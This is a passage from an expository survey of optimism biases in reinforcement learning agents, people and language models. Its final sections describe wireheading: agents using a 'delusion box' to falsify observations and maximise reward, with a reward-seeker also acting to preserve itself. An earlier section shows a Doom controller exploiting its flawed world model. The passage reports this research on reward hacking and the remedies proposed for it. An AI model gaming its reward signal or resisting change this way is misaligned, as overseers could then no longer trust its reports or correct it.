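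Using two tables can also make the estimates too low. If one lever is worth 1, another is worth 0, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 1, the higher of two ordinary estimates averages 1.20. Table A will favor the worse lever 24% of the time, so B's estimate for A's favorite averages only 0.76. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) proposes another correction, which keeps several estimates of each action's value and compares actions by their lowest estimates.

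DeepMind's Atari program, DQN, also used Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared its estimates of future reward with the rewards it then collected, and found that the estimates were too high in all 49 games they tested. These games contain no randomness, so the errors came from the network itself.

Overestimation does no harm if it raises every value equally, because the ranking of actions stays the same. DQN played Pong perfectly despite slightly overestimating action values, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply.

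DQN already kept an older copy of its network, which it replaced every 10,000 steps. In the corrected version, Double DQN, the current network chooses the next action and the older copy evaluates it. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When the programs started from positions that a human expert had reached, it rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. Scores fell in some games, including Centipede, where the score dropped from 63% to 21%. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. One reason is that the two networks are identical just after each copying, so the same estimates are used both to choose the action and to evaluate it.

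Programmers sometimes make agents optimistic on purpose, by adding a bonus to rarely tried actions so that the agent explores where it has most to learn. Maximization bias is not designed to guide exploration, and it can lead the agent to repeat actions it has already tried many times.

### Values that assume impossible choices

Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier's *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018) describes another error in Q-learning, called delusional bias, which can occur without noise. An agent in a large world can't store a separate value for every state, so it calculates values from a formula with a limited number of adjustable weights. One weight may affect choices in several states, which makes some combinations of choices impossible. Q-learning takes the highest value in each state separately, even when those choices can't be combined.

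Their example amounts to four rooms in a row, where the agent can go on or stop. Going on from room 4 pays 2. Stopping in room 1 pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent straight to room 4. Nothing else pays. For the middle rooms, the agent's formula has a single weight, w:

Room 2: going on is worth 0.8w, stopping is worth 0

Room 3: going on is worth −w, stopping is worth 0

A positive w makes the agent go on in room 2 and stop in room 3, and a negative w does the opposite. No value of w makes it go on in both rooms, so it can't walk to the payment of 2. The best available policy is to stop in room 1 and collect the 2 if it reaches room 4 by chance. This policy is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

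Q-learning doesn't find this policy. When w is negative, going on in room 3 looks valuable, so the update raises the value of going on in room 2. But this also increases w, which lowers the value in room 3 that justified the update. In the example, w settles at a compromise of about −0.24, which also makes the agent stop in room 4, so it earns only 0.3. The student makes a similar mistake when he values a plan on the assumption that he will work tomorrow and then doesn't work.

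Lu and colleagues address this by storing each value with the choices it assumes. Before passing a value back, the algorithm checks whether a single policy could make all those choices. If not, it discards the value and uses an alternative it has kept. In the example, the apparent value of 2 beyond room 2 assumes the choice "go on in room 3," which conflicts with going on in room 2, so the algorithm discards that value. On small grids, ordinary methods learned worthless policies in 19 of 20 trials, while the new method came close to the best possible result.

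Delusional bias can make values too low as well as too high, and neither more data nor a larger network of fixed size removes it. The full remedy is impractical for large networks because the stored alternatives multiply and checking them is extremely hard. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the strict check with a penalty for inconsistent values and keeps several candidate networks in case one proves to be a dead end.

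### When good news counts for more

These programs treat gains and losses alike, and their optimism comes from how they combine estimates. An agent can also overestimate the value of a single lever, with nothing to compare it to, if it learns faster from good surprises than from bad ones.

Let the lever pay 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. After a payment, the estimate Q rises by a(1 − Q), and after a failure it falls by bQ. As with the agent that learned faster from lions than from grass, the estimate comes to rest where the average rise equals the average fall:

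p × a(1 − Q) = (1 − p) × bQ

Solving for Q gives

Q = a·p / (a·p + b(1 − p))

If a and b are equal, Q is p and the estimate is correct. If p is 0.5, a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, Q is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The table also shows a pessimistic learner, with the two rates reversed:

| True chance of payment | Optimist's estimate (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) | Pessimist's estimate (a = 0.1, b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 4% |
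| 20% | 43% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 92% | 57% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% |

More pulls don't help, because the millionth failure still counts a third as much as the millionth payment.

The optimist still ranks these levers correctly, but it can choose wrongly between one of them and an option it values accurately. For example, a lever that always gives a reward of 0.6 produces no surprises once the agent has learned its value, so the agent's estimate is correct. The optimist will still give it up for a lever that gives a reward of 1 half the time, even though that lever averages only 0.5.

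### Experiments on people

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, looked for unequal learning rates in people. Their subjects chose between two options, each of which paid off either 25% or 75% of the time, for stakes of €0.50. There were four such pairs, and each came up 24 times. The researchers then estimated the learning rates that best reproduced each person's choices. According to Inserm, the French medical research institute, people gave good news 50% more weight than bad on average. Someone whose learning rate is 1.5 times as high for good news as for bad will come to believe that an even chance is a 60% chance.

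Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people favor all good news or only good news about what they have chosen. In one experiment, 20 people saw only the result of their own choice, and they again learned more from better-than-expected results. In the other, 20 people also saw what the rejected option would have paid. The pattern reversed for the rejected option, and they learned more when it did worse than expected. They gave extra weight to results suggesting that they had chosen well.

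The same bias appeared when the options were equally good, when one was better, and when the better and worse options swapped halfway through. People with a stronger bias were more likely to settle on a favorite between two equally good options.

### Is it a bias or a habit?

Researchers infer learning rates from choices, but other things can produce the same choices. Any learner would repeat a choice after a win, but someone who tends to repeat their last choice out of habit also does so after a loss. A model with no term for habit can fit this pattern only if losses have little effect on learning, so the estimated value of b is low. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* therefore compares unequal learning rates with action repetition as rival explanations.

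Palminteri and colleagues tested a model with this kind of habit. It scored worse than their confirmation-bias model (165.2 against 155.0, where lower is better), which is evidence against one version of the objection.

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, raised a subtler one. An ideal learner that starts with no idea how often a lever pays should use this estimate after n pulls:

(number of payments + 1) / (n + 2)

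This amounts to a learning rate of 1/3 for the first result, 1/4 for the second and 1/23 for the twenty-first, whether the result is good or bad. Late in the task, a loss barely changes the estimate, so the learner keeps pulling the same lever. Godara simulated such learners and fitted the usual model, which assumes constant learning rates, and the fit showed a bias the learners didn't have.

Godara then reanalyzed the data from Palminteri's experiments. When the comparison allowed for the number of adjustable parameters, the ideal learner described most people best, though the average difference in fit between it and the biased learner was small. Without that allowance, the biased learner fitted better. Godara doesn't conclude that people are ideal learners, but suggests that they may combine some bias with falling learning rates. That seems the fairest reading, and it means the published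 figures probably overstate the bias.

He proposes to test the two theories by asking people to choose between a familiar lever and a new one whose value lies between the theories' predictions for the familiar one. After many pulls of a lever that pays half the time, an unbiased learner values it at 0.5 and the optimist in the table at 0.75. If the new lever is worth 0.6, the unbiased learner should switch to it and the optimist should stay with the familiar one. The new lever should probably pay a fixed 0.6, because a biased learner would overrate another gamble too.

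The direction of the bias is also in doubt. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* notes that studies have reached different conclusions about whether people learn more from good surprises or bad ones, and examines how people's initial expectations affect the answer.

### Can the bias improve decisions?

An agent can choose well with inaccurate values if they make the better option stand out. *Three heads are better than two* cites work by Cazé and van der Meer, who showed in 2013 that unequal learning rates can separate options better than equal ones. Optimism helps in this way when rewards are rare. In the table, the optimist's values for levers that give rewards 10% and 20% of the time are 18 points apart, while the true gap is 10, so an agent that chooses noisily would pick the better lever more often. Optimism hurts when rewards are common. For levers that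 give rewards 80% and 90% of the time, the optimist's gap is only 4 points, while the pessimist's is 18.

Confirmation bias can help by keeping an agent from abandoning a good option after a little bad luck. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* uses simulations to extend this benefit from individuals to groups. Godara replies that the earlier simulations compared biased agents with unbiased ones whose learning rates never fall. A falling rate makes an agent just as steady without giving it a false belief, at least while the options stay the same.

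Brains may also use unequal rates to keep track of risk. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports "optimistic" cells, which learn quickly from good surprises and slowly from bad ones, and "pessimistic" cells, which do the opposite. For a lever that gives a reward of 1 on half of pulls, cells with the rates in the table would settle at 0.75 and 0.25, but both would settle at 0.5 if the lever always gave 0.5. The gap between the cells reflects how much the reward varies, and their average can still be right.

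### The same tests on language models

Language models can do these tasks without further training by reading a list of earlier choices and results in the prompt. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues gave Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, a version of Lefebvre's task with slot machines in four casinos (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024). Over 50 runs, the fitted learning rates were 0.87 after good surprises and 0.10 after bad ones. By the formula above, a learner with those rates would estimate a 50% chance of winning as 90%.

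The bias reversed for machines the model hadn't chosen, as it does in people, and disappeared when the prompt attributed the results to someone else's play. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) found a weaker version in four other models across five tasks, with learning rates of 0.48 for results that supported the model's choice and 0.17 for results that contradicted it.

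Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks solely to maximize reward in these tasks. The networks showed the same pattern, and the researchers took this as a sign that the bias is rational. Godara's result suggests another explanation. Networks trained this way come close to ideal learners, and the standard analysis finds a bias in ideal learners even though they have none.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gives more reason to suspect habit. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose between two options, X and Y, that were rewarded equally often. People split their choices about evenly. The models nearly always began with X, and an early win there often kept them on it. When their answers were made more random, they chose each option half the time on average, but individual runs still heavily favored one option. The study fitted these choices with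 a single learning rate for good and bad outcomes, so a small initial preference can become a persistent one even if the models don't learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones.

Hayes and colleagues found that models also tended to overrate machines that had paid more than the one beside them during training. In one task, a machine that paid $18 next to one that paid $15 could seem better than a machine that paid $21 next to one that paid $24. When the prompt stated which machine had paid more in each round, the models in that task chose the machine that had paid more than its neighbor 93% of the time, compared with 62.5% for an ideal chooser. Gemma-7b, which had only been trained to predict text, showed much the same preference, so training on human feedback can't be the only cause.

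Optimism in forecasts is easier to measure because it doesn't depend on a model of how the forecaster learns. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 language models on 60 mirrored pairs of scenarios and found that 14 favored good outcomes, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models leaned toward bad ones. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased it in all four pairs of Llama models, so a developer's choices in that training can make a model's forecasts more or less optimistic.

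## Can planning turn a wish into a prediction?

An agent with a perfectly accurate world model can still be too optimistic if it plans backward from success. An ordinary planner considers an action and predicts what will follow, while a backward planner assumes that things went well and infers which actions probably led there. Researchers call this planning as inference, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces the framework to a 2003 paper by Attias. The framework is attractive because it lets an agent plan with tools that statisticians developed for drawing conclusions from evidence.

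Suppose a traveler assumes that she caught a 3 pm flight. She can infer that she probably left home by noon, which gives her a useful plan. But the same assumption also makes it more likely that the roads were clear, which she can't control. She turns a wish into a prediction if she counts on clear roads and leaves at one.

### A lottery ticket that looks like a bargain

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows how the method works and where it fails. The planner imagines an event called success, whose probability is proportional to e^reward, so success is much more likely when the reward is high. It then assumes that success happened and applies Bayes' rule to every possible course of events:

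P(events | success) ∝ P(events) × e^(total reward)

Let a lottery ticket pay 5 with a probability of 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The planner weighs the two outcomes like this:

| Outcome | True probability | Weight (e^reward) | Probability × weight | Probability after assuming success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket pays 5 | 0.01 | 148.4 | 1.48 | 0.60 |
| Ticket pays 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

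The inferred chance of winning has risen from 1% to 60%. The planner values the ticket at the logarithm of the summed weights, log(1.48 + 0.99), or about 0.9, but the ticket's true average is 0.05. An agent that always picks the option it values most would therefore choose the ticket over a sure 0.5.

Unlike Brunnermeier and Parker's lottery buyer, this agent gets no pleasure from hoping. Levine's explanation is that the method treats the agent as if it could influence the world as well as its own actions, with a penalty that depends on how far it changes the true probabilities. For example, an agent that could raise its chance of winning to 60% would collect 3 on average. Subtracting a penalty of 2.1 (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) leaves 0.9.

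Higher stakes make the error worse. If every reward is ten times as large, the ticket pays 50 and the sure payment is 5. An ordinary planner would make the same choice as before, but this one now values the ticket at 45.4 and is practically certain of winning.

The error disappears in a world without chance, because each plan then has only one possible outcome and the agent can't assume good luck. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) identifies randomness in the world as the reason different kinds of inference give different plans. It also describes a separate weakness in methods that infer one fixed sequence of actions, which is that the agent can't react to what happens along the way.

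### Letting only the actions change

Levine's correction is to let the inference change the probabilities of the agent's actions but not the probabilities of what the world does in response. The value of an action, Q, then changes from the first of these formulas to the second:

Without the correction: Q = r + log Σ P(s′) e^V(s′)

With the correction: Q = r + Σ P(s′) V(s′)

The second formula uses an ordinary average, so the ticket is worth 0.05 again and the sure payment is worth more. To keep some variety in its behavior, Levine's planner chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value. It takes the sure payment 61% of the time, up from 40% before the correction. With rewards ten times as large, it takes the sure payment 99% of the time.

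Researchers still use this correction. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) applies it and notes that a common simplification that omits it biases the inferred behavior of the world toward valuable outcomes. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead infers whole policies, weighting each by its expected return. The expected return of "always buy the ticket" includes the losing tickets, so a lucky win can't make that policy look good.

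A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggested that people make the uncorrected error because the brain plans by inference but is "a bit sloppy" about which things it controls. In Wentworth's example of a Civilization player at 10 pm, one part of the player's brain predicts that he will keep playing, and another requires that he not be tired tomorrow. Both can be satisfied if staying up doesn't make him tired, so on this view the brain lowers the probability that it will, although that depends on his body and not on his choice. Another commenter pointed out that a single large network may learn how sights, actions and outcomes are correlated without marking which causes which. The same network could then produce predictions, plans and wishful thinking, and something would have to distinguish them.

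In Byrnes's account, a biased thought survives because it is pleasant, whereas this idea only requires the player to plan for a good outcome. The idea also covers the gambler who overrates his next ticket, a case that Wentworth's theory of two planners struggles to explain. But the first commenter called it "kinda vibesy", and neither commenter offered evidence. Researchers could test it by reminding people which parts of a plan they can't control and checking whether their predictions become more accurate.

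### Agents that are told they will succeed

Some agents learn to act by imitating past successes, and they can make the same mistake without calculating any values. The best known is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of network as language models. It trains on records of past episodes, each labeled with its return, and learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return that followed. To use it, an operator enters the return they want. In the loop that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the network predicts an action, the agent takes it, and the program subtracts the reward received from the target before the next prediction. If the target is too low, the agent may imitate mediocre play, and if it is too high, the network has no matching examples.

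In effect, the operator tells the agent that a high return is coming and asks what it would do in that case. In the lottery, every past episode with a return of 5 began with buying a ticket, so an agent told to expect 5 always buys one.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed the fault in a small gambling game with three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and a third is also a losing gamble. The training data contain each action equally often. Of the episodes that returned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the gamble that happened to pay off. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies this mixture and averages

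2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

With more data, the agent would only copy the mixture more exactly. It treats luck as skill because the successful episodes don't record how often the gamble failed.

Paster and colleagues proved the condition under which such an agent can reliably reach its target: knowing that an episode reached the target must give no extra information about how the world responded to the agent's actions. A return of 1 fails this condition because it shows that the gamble succeeded. The condition is similar to Levine's correction, which also lets the assumption of success change the agent's expectations about its own actions but not about how the world will respond.

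Their remedy, ESPER, relabels past episodes. One network sorts the episodes into groups, and training discourages groupings that would help a second network predict what the environment does next. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. In the gambling game, a group can hold every episode with the same gamble, wins and losses together, so all of them get the label −2.5. When an agent is asked for a return of 1, the safe action is now the only one with that label.

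ESPER scored the full 1.0 in the gambling game, while the ordinary agent scored at most −0.02. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games, a strong method based on learned values won 70%, and the ordinary agent won 57%. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of five million steps didn't help the ordinary agent. ESPER's weakness is that it must learn to predict the world well enough to tell luck from skill.

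Imitating success sometimes works. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces these failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the designer wants. Suppose the designer cares only about success, and an agent chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 20% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. Two thirds of its successes come from the better action, so imitating them raises its success rate from 30% to about 33%. The improvement is safe but small, and the paper finds that excessive caution is the method's main failing when the goals match. In the lottery they don't match, because the agent counts winning 5 as success while the designer wants a high average.

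### Cheating in a simulated game

So far the planner has known the true probabilities. Most agents have to learn a world model from experience, and a planner that searches hard for a good plan will also find the places where the model is wrong. As in the winner's curse, a plan may look best only because the model overrates it.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this in *World Models* (2018) with an agent that learned to play part of the video game Doom inside its own simulation. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model to predict the next image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model.

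The controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither movement works in the real game. The controller could read the world model's internal state, which made the model's flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

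Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulation less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness it contains:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the controller scored nearly perfectly in its simulation but did worse than random play in the real game. At that setting, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn from. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the tricks unreliable and forced the controller to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the simulation too hard to learn in. The best temperature had to be found by testing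 in the real game, and individual scores varied widely.

This agent's world model was trained only for accuracy, and the agent received no reward for its beliefs. Demski and Byrnes recommend this separation, and it kept reward from corrupting the model's predictions. However, the controller still sought out predictions that were already wrong.

Better planners don't necessarily avoid the problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested two common methods that refine a plan over many rounds, using world models that other researchers had released. It counted the tasks that the final plan failed but a plan from an earlier round would have solved. In these cases, further planning turned a working plan into a failing one while improving its predicted result. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of these failures.

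*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real world. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when an agent has many policies to choose from. It also derives a "safe horizon", a plan length within which an agent can avoid a milder form of the problem. Errors build up in long plans. A model that gets 99 steps in 100 right predicts a whole 10-step plan correctly about 90% of the time, but a 100-step plan only about 37% of the time.

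### Places that can't disappoint

A world model can also mislead an agent that never plans ahead, if the agent learns its values from imagined experience. In a design called Dyna, the agent updates its values after each real step, then updates them again using steps simulated with its world model. The agent therefore needs less real experience, which can be slow or expensive to collect.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) shows the danger in a simple grid world. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the center, and it can't enter the border around the edge. The world model wrongly predicts that a step toward the border leads into it, and every place starts with an estimated value of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step toward the border then seems worth 0.9. The true value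 of a place twenty steps from the goal is about 0.14, so an agent there walks into the border.

The agent can't enter the border, so it never gets the experience that would correct the value. Aminmansour and colleagues call such a value hallucinated. After 100,000 steps, three kinds of Dyna agent still had high values along the edge of the grid.

The same thing seems to happen in tasks that weren't designed to cause it. In two of three standard tests, the three kinds of agent did worse than plain Q-learning, which uses no imagined practice, so their practice did more harm than good. Letting the world model continue to learn didn't reliably help. An agent that overvalues a place may discover the mistake on the way there, but one that undervalues a place stays away and never finds out.

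Aminmansour and colleagues' remedy is to run the world model backward. The agent starts from a place it has visited, imagines how it might have got there, and updates the values of those imagined earlier places. The values of imaginary places are then based on those of real places, and not the reverse. When the researchers trained the model in advance, this version learned best in all three tests. The model still makes up places that don't exist, but their values do much less damage.

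### Rejecting imaginary goals

Another remedy is to lower the estimated returns of plans that the agent's world model can't support. Researchers often train several models on the same experience and penalize plans when the models disagree about them. If three models predict returns of 5, 5 and 5 for one plan and 14, 2 and 2 for another, the second has the higher average, 6 against 5. Subtracting the standard deviation from each average leaves 5 for the first plan and 0.3 for the second. Aminmansour and colleagues describe related methods that cut imagined episodes short or give uncertain updates less weight. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that estimates of uncertainty help but don't fully solve the problem. Such estimates can't reveal an error that all the models share, and they may steer the agent away from a good plan merely because it is new.

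In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) train a separate part of the agent to judge whether the agent can reach a goal. They test it in a game where the player crosses a field of lava to find a sword and a shield, and needs both to kill a monster. One network proposes situations to aim for, but about 3% of them can't exist in the game, such as a field without a player in it. Another 5% can exist but are out of reach, such as having no sword after picking one up, since the player can't drop items.

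Even these low rates can mislead a planner, because it compares many goals and favors the attractive ones. If 8% of goals are imaginary and the agent considers twenty, there is an 81% chance that at least one is imaginary.

The evaluator learns to estimate how many steps it takes to get from one situation to another. The estimate is zero at the goal, rises by one for each step away from it, and is infinite if the game ends before the agent gets there. An evaluator trained only on goals the agent reached would have no examples of impossible ones and might rate every goal as reachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore drew half of the training goals from the current game, a quarter from other games, and a quarter from the network that generates goals.

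They added the evaluator to several existing agents. The agents made fewer plans around impossible goals and did better on new layouts after training on only 50. A Dyna agent also learned better values when the evaluator rejected imagined steps that were impossible. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares the evaluator to a firewall, and both works take the idea from research on how people evaluate their own beliefs. The evaluator gains nothing by approving an attractive goal, so it is an example of the protected predictive part that Demski wanted. The games were simple enough for the researchers to calculate which goals were possible, which nobody can do for most real tasks.

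### When an agent's own actions look like evidence

An agent can also misjudge the world by imitating someone who knows more than it does. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trains on records of the expert's games that leave out how the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

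When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in every game it was trained on, the chosen box held the prize, so it predicts with certainty that it will win, though its real chance is 50%. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, but only the expert's choices are evidence, because the expert knows the location.

Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's own actions as interventions, a term from the study of causation for changes imposed from outside. For the position of the prize, θ, and an action, a:

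If the expert chose: P(θ | a) = 1 when θ is the chosen box

If the model chose: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 0.5

The model may still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it chose that box. Ortega and colleagues mention a similar mechanism in the brain. When the brain sends a command to move, it also sends a copy to the senses, so that the effects of the movement can be told apart from outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

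The delusion can survive contrary evidence. In another example, the best of five levers pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. An expert picks the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitating this expert pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. Its probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it treats its own choice as an expert's, the probability instead rises to 33%, because an expert's choice of lever 3 would be stronger evidence for that lever than the missing payout is against it.

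Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty pulls. In two of the three deluded runs, the agent settled on a wrong lever. In one of those, it chose lever 3 nineteen times and was rewarded only five times. In all three corrected runs, the agent was mostly choosing the best lever by the end. Three runs are too few to measure how often the delusion occurs, but the calculation shows why it occurs.

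A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends partly on those it has already written. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine someone asking a model who wrote a research paper. The model lacks the answer and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model then treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and goes on to defend its guess. This delusion is weaker when the prompt contains the relevant facts, because the model has less to infer from its own words.

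### Learning from the results

Ortega and colleagues' method for training out the delusion requires an expert who, after the model acts, reveals what they would have done in that situation. Douglas and colleagues found that the model doesn't need the expert if it trains on its own games and their results. In the box game, the box it picked would hold the prize only half the time, so it would learn to predict 50%. If half of its training games still came from the expert and it couldn't tell them from its own, it would predict 75%.

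They tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change. Experts who knew the whole code supplied the first training data, so the model learned that the lock opens once someone has set the last switches. It then trained on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. A measure of the gap between its predictions of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 means no delusion. The model still lacked the code and opened the lock about as often as before (17% of the time, up from 16%), but it had mostly stopped predicting that its guesses were right.

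Training a model on its own games also corrects its tendency to avoid a good move because of later mistakes that it wouldn't make. This is the opposite of the delusional Q-learner's error, which was to rely on later choices that it couldn't make. Suppose an agent picks a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. Players who choose at random therefore win only a quarter of the games they start with a diamond. A model imitating their wins starts with a diamond just a third of the time, although it would always follow a first diamond with two more. If it keeps imitating its own wins, its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of this training raised a model's average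 score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

Douglas and colleagues used small models and simple games, and left full-sized language models for later work. They point out that the usual methods for turning a text predictor into an assistant also train it on its own output, which may reduce both faults. However, the results have to come from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text ends up on the web and in its next training set, training will only reinforce the model's mistakes. The guess about Maxwell, for example, would then appear in the training data as if a person had written it.

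## Would an agent falsify its own evidence?

The guess about Maxwell would enter the training data by accident, and the model would gain nothing from it. But an agent that understands where its evidence comes from might falsify that evidence on purpose. Researchers call this wireheading when the agent does it to raise its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the term to 1954 experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centers compulsively stimulated themselves and neglected food.

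### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a device called a delusion box that sits between an agent and the world. The box changes each observation according to a program the agent has written, and the agent sees only the result. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use it.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of what it observes. Suppose that honest work brings an average reward of 0.6 and that the box can display the maximum, 1, at every step. The agent isn't sure at first that it has such a box. If p is its probability that it does, the choices are worth:

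Using the box: at least p × 1

Not using it: at most p × 0.6 + (1 − p) × 1

The second line is based on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give the maximum reward anyway. Even so, the agent will use the box once p is above 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71, and exploring can make it as sure as it needs to be. A higher average reward for honest work only delays the switch. With an average of 0.9, the threshold is 0.91.

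The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal, such as checkmate, as soon as possible. But its designer has defined the goal by what the agent observes, so a picture of checkmate counts as checkmate. In Ring and Orseau's setup, the value of success halves with each step of delay. If the box can display the right observations in 3 steps and winning takes 10, the agent will use the box even if it gives the box only a 1 in 128 chance of working.

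The prediction-seeking agent is rewarded for predicting its next observation correctly. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent sets the box to show something simple and never gets a prediction wrong again. Rewarding accurate forecasts is therefore flawed, because a forecaster that can choose what happens next, or what it sees of what happens, can get a perfect score without knowing anything about the world.

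Only the knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the world. It tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can, and a box that displays what the agent chose can't rule out any theory about what lies behind it. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent may be the most suitable design for a general artificial intelligence. That conclusion seems premature, because people mostly want agents to do things other than collect knowledge.

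These are theoretical arguments about ideal agents. Ring and Orseau based all four agents on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable world. No computer could run AIXI itself. They called their conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments" because most fall short of proofs. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would take control of its own reward channel. Both arguments concern an agent that plans to get reward, and Turner argued that training with reward doesn't necessarily produce one.

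An agent can use the box and still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can alter the agent's program. There, a reward-seeking agent with a box already has the maximum reward, so it only has to stay intact and keep the box running. Under some simplifying assumptions, it behaves exactly like an agent that seeks only to survive. It can watch for threats because it falsifies only the reward and still sees everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world, so they can't see threats.

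### Valuing the world instead of the signal

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed building agents that calculate utility, a number for how good an outcome is, from the state of the world in a model. The agent first learns this model from its actions and observations. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard noticed that he judged his own life in the same way, by what he believed about the world rather than by what he could see at the moment. When his dogs were out of sight, he believed that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they really were happy.

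Compare two agents that are offered the box that always displays 1. Both know that it works and that no work will get done if they rely on it:

| Choice | Signal the agent will see | Work the agent expects to get done |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The box | 1 | 0 |

The two agents predict the same consequences and differ only in what they maximize. The one that maximizes the signal chooses the box, while the one that maximizes what it believes the signal measures chooses to work.

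The second agent could also try to do the work with the box switched on, but it couldn't see what it was working on. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent watches an on/off switch that keeps its position for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses the box to cover the switch with a false image, it averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the box alone, even though nothing forbids using it. Hibbard notes that the agent would lose this reason to keep looking in a perfectly predictable world.

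Hibbard's proposal is difficult to apply because the designer has to define utility before the agent has learned its model. A designer who wants John Smith to be healthy must describe John Smith and health well enough for the agent to find them in whatever model it learns. The description may match nothing in that model, or it may match the wrong thing. Hibbard supported the proposal with two worked examples but gave no general proof.

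He proved that such an agent won't rewrite its utility function to make delusion attractive, because it would judge the rewrite by its current one. The proof assumes that nothing else can alter the agent's program, that the discount factor is constant, and that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain.

### Reward as evidence

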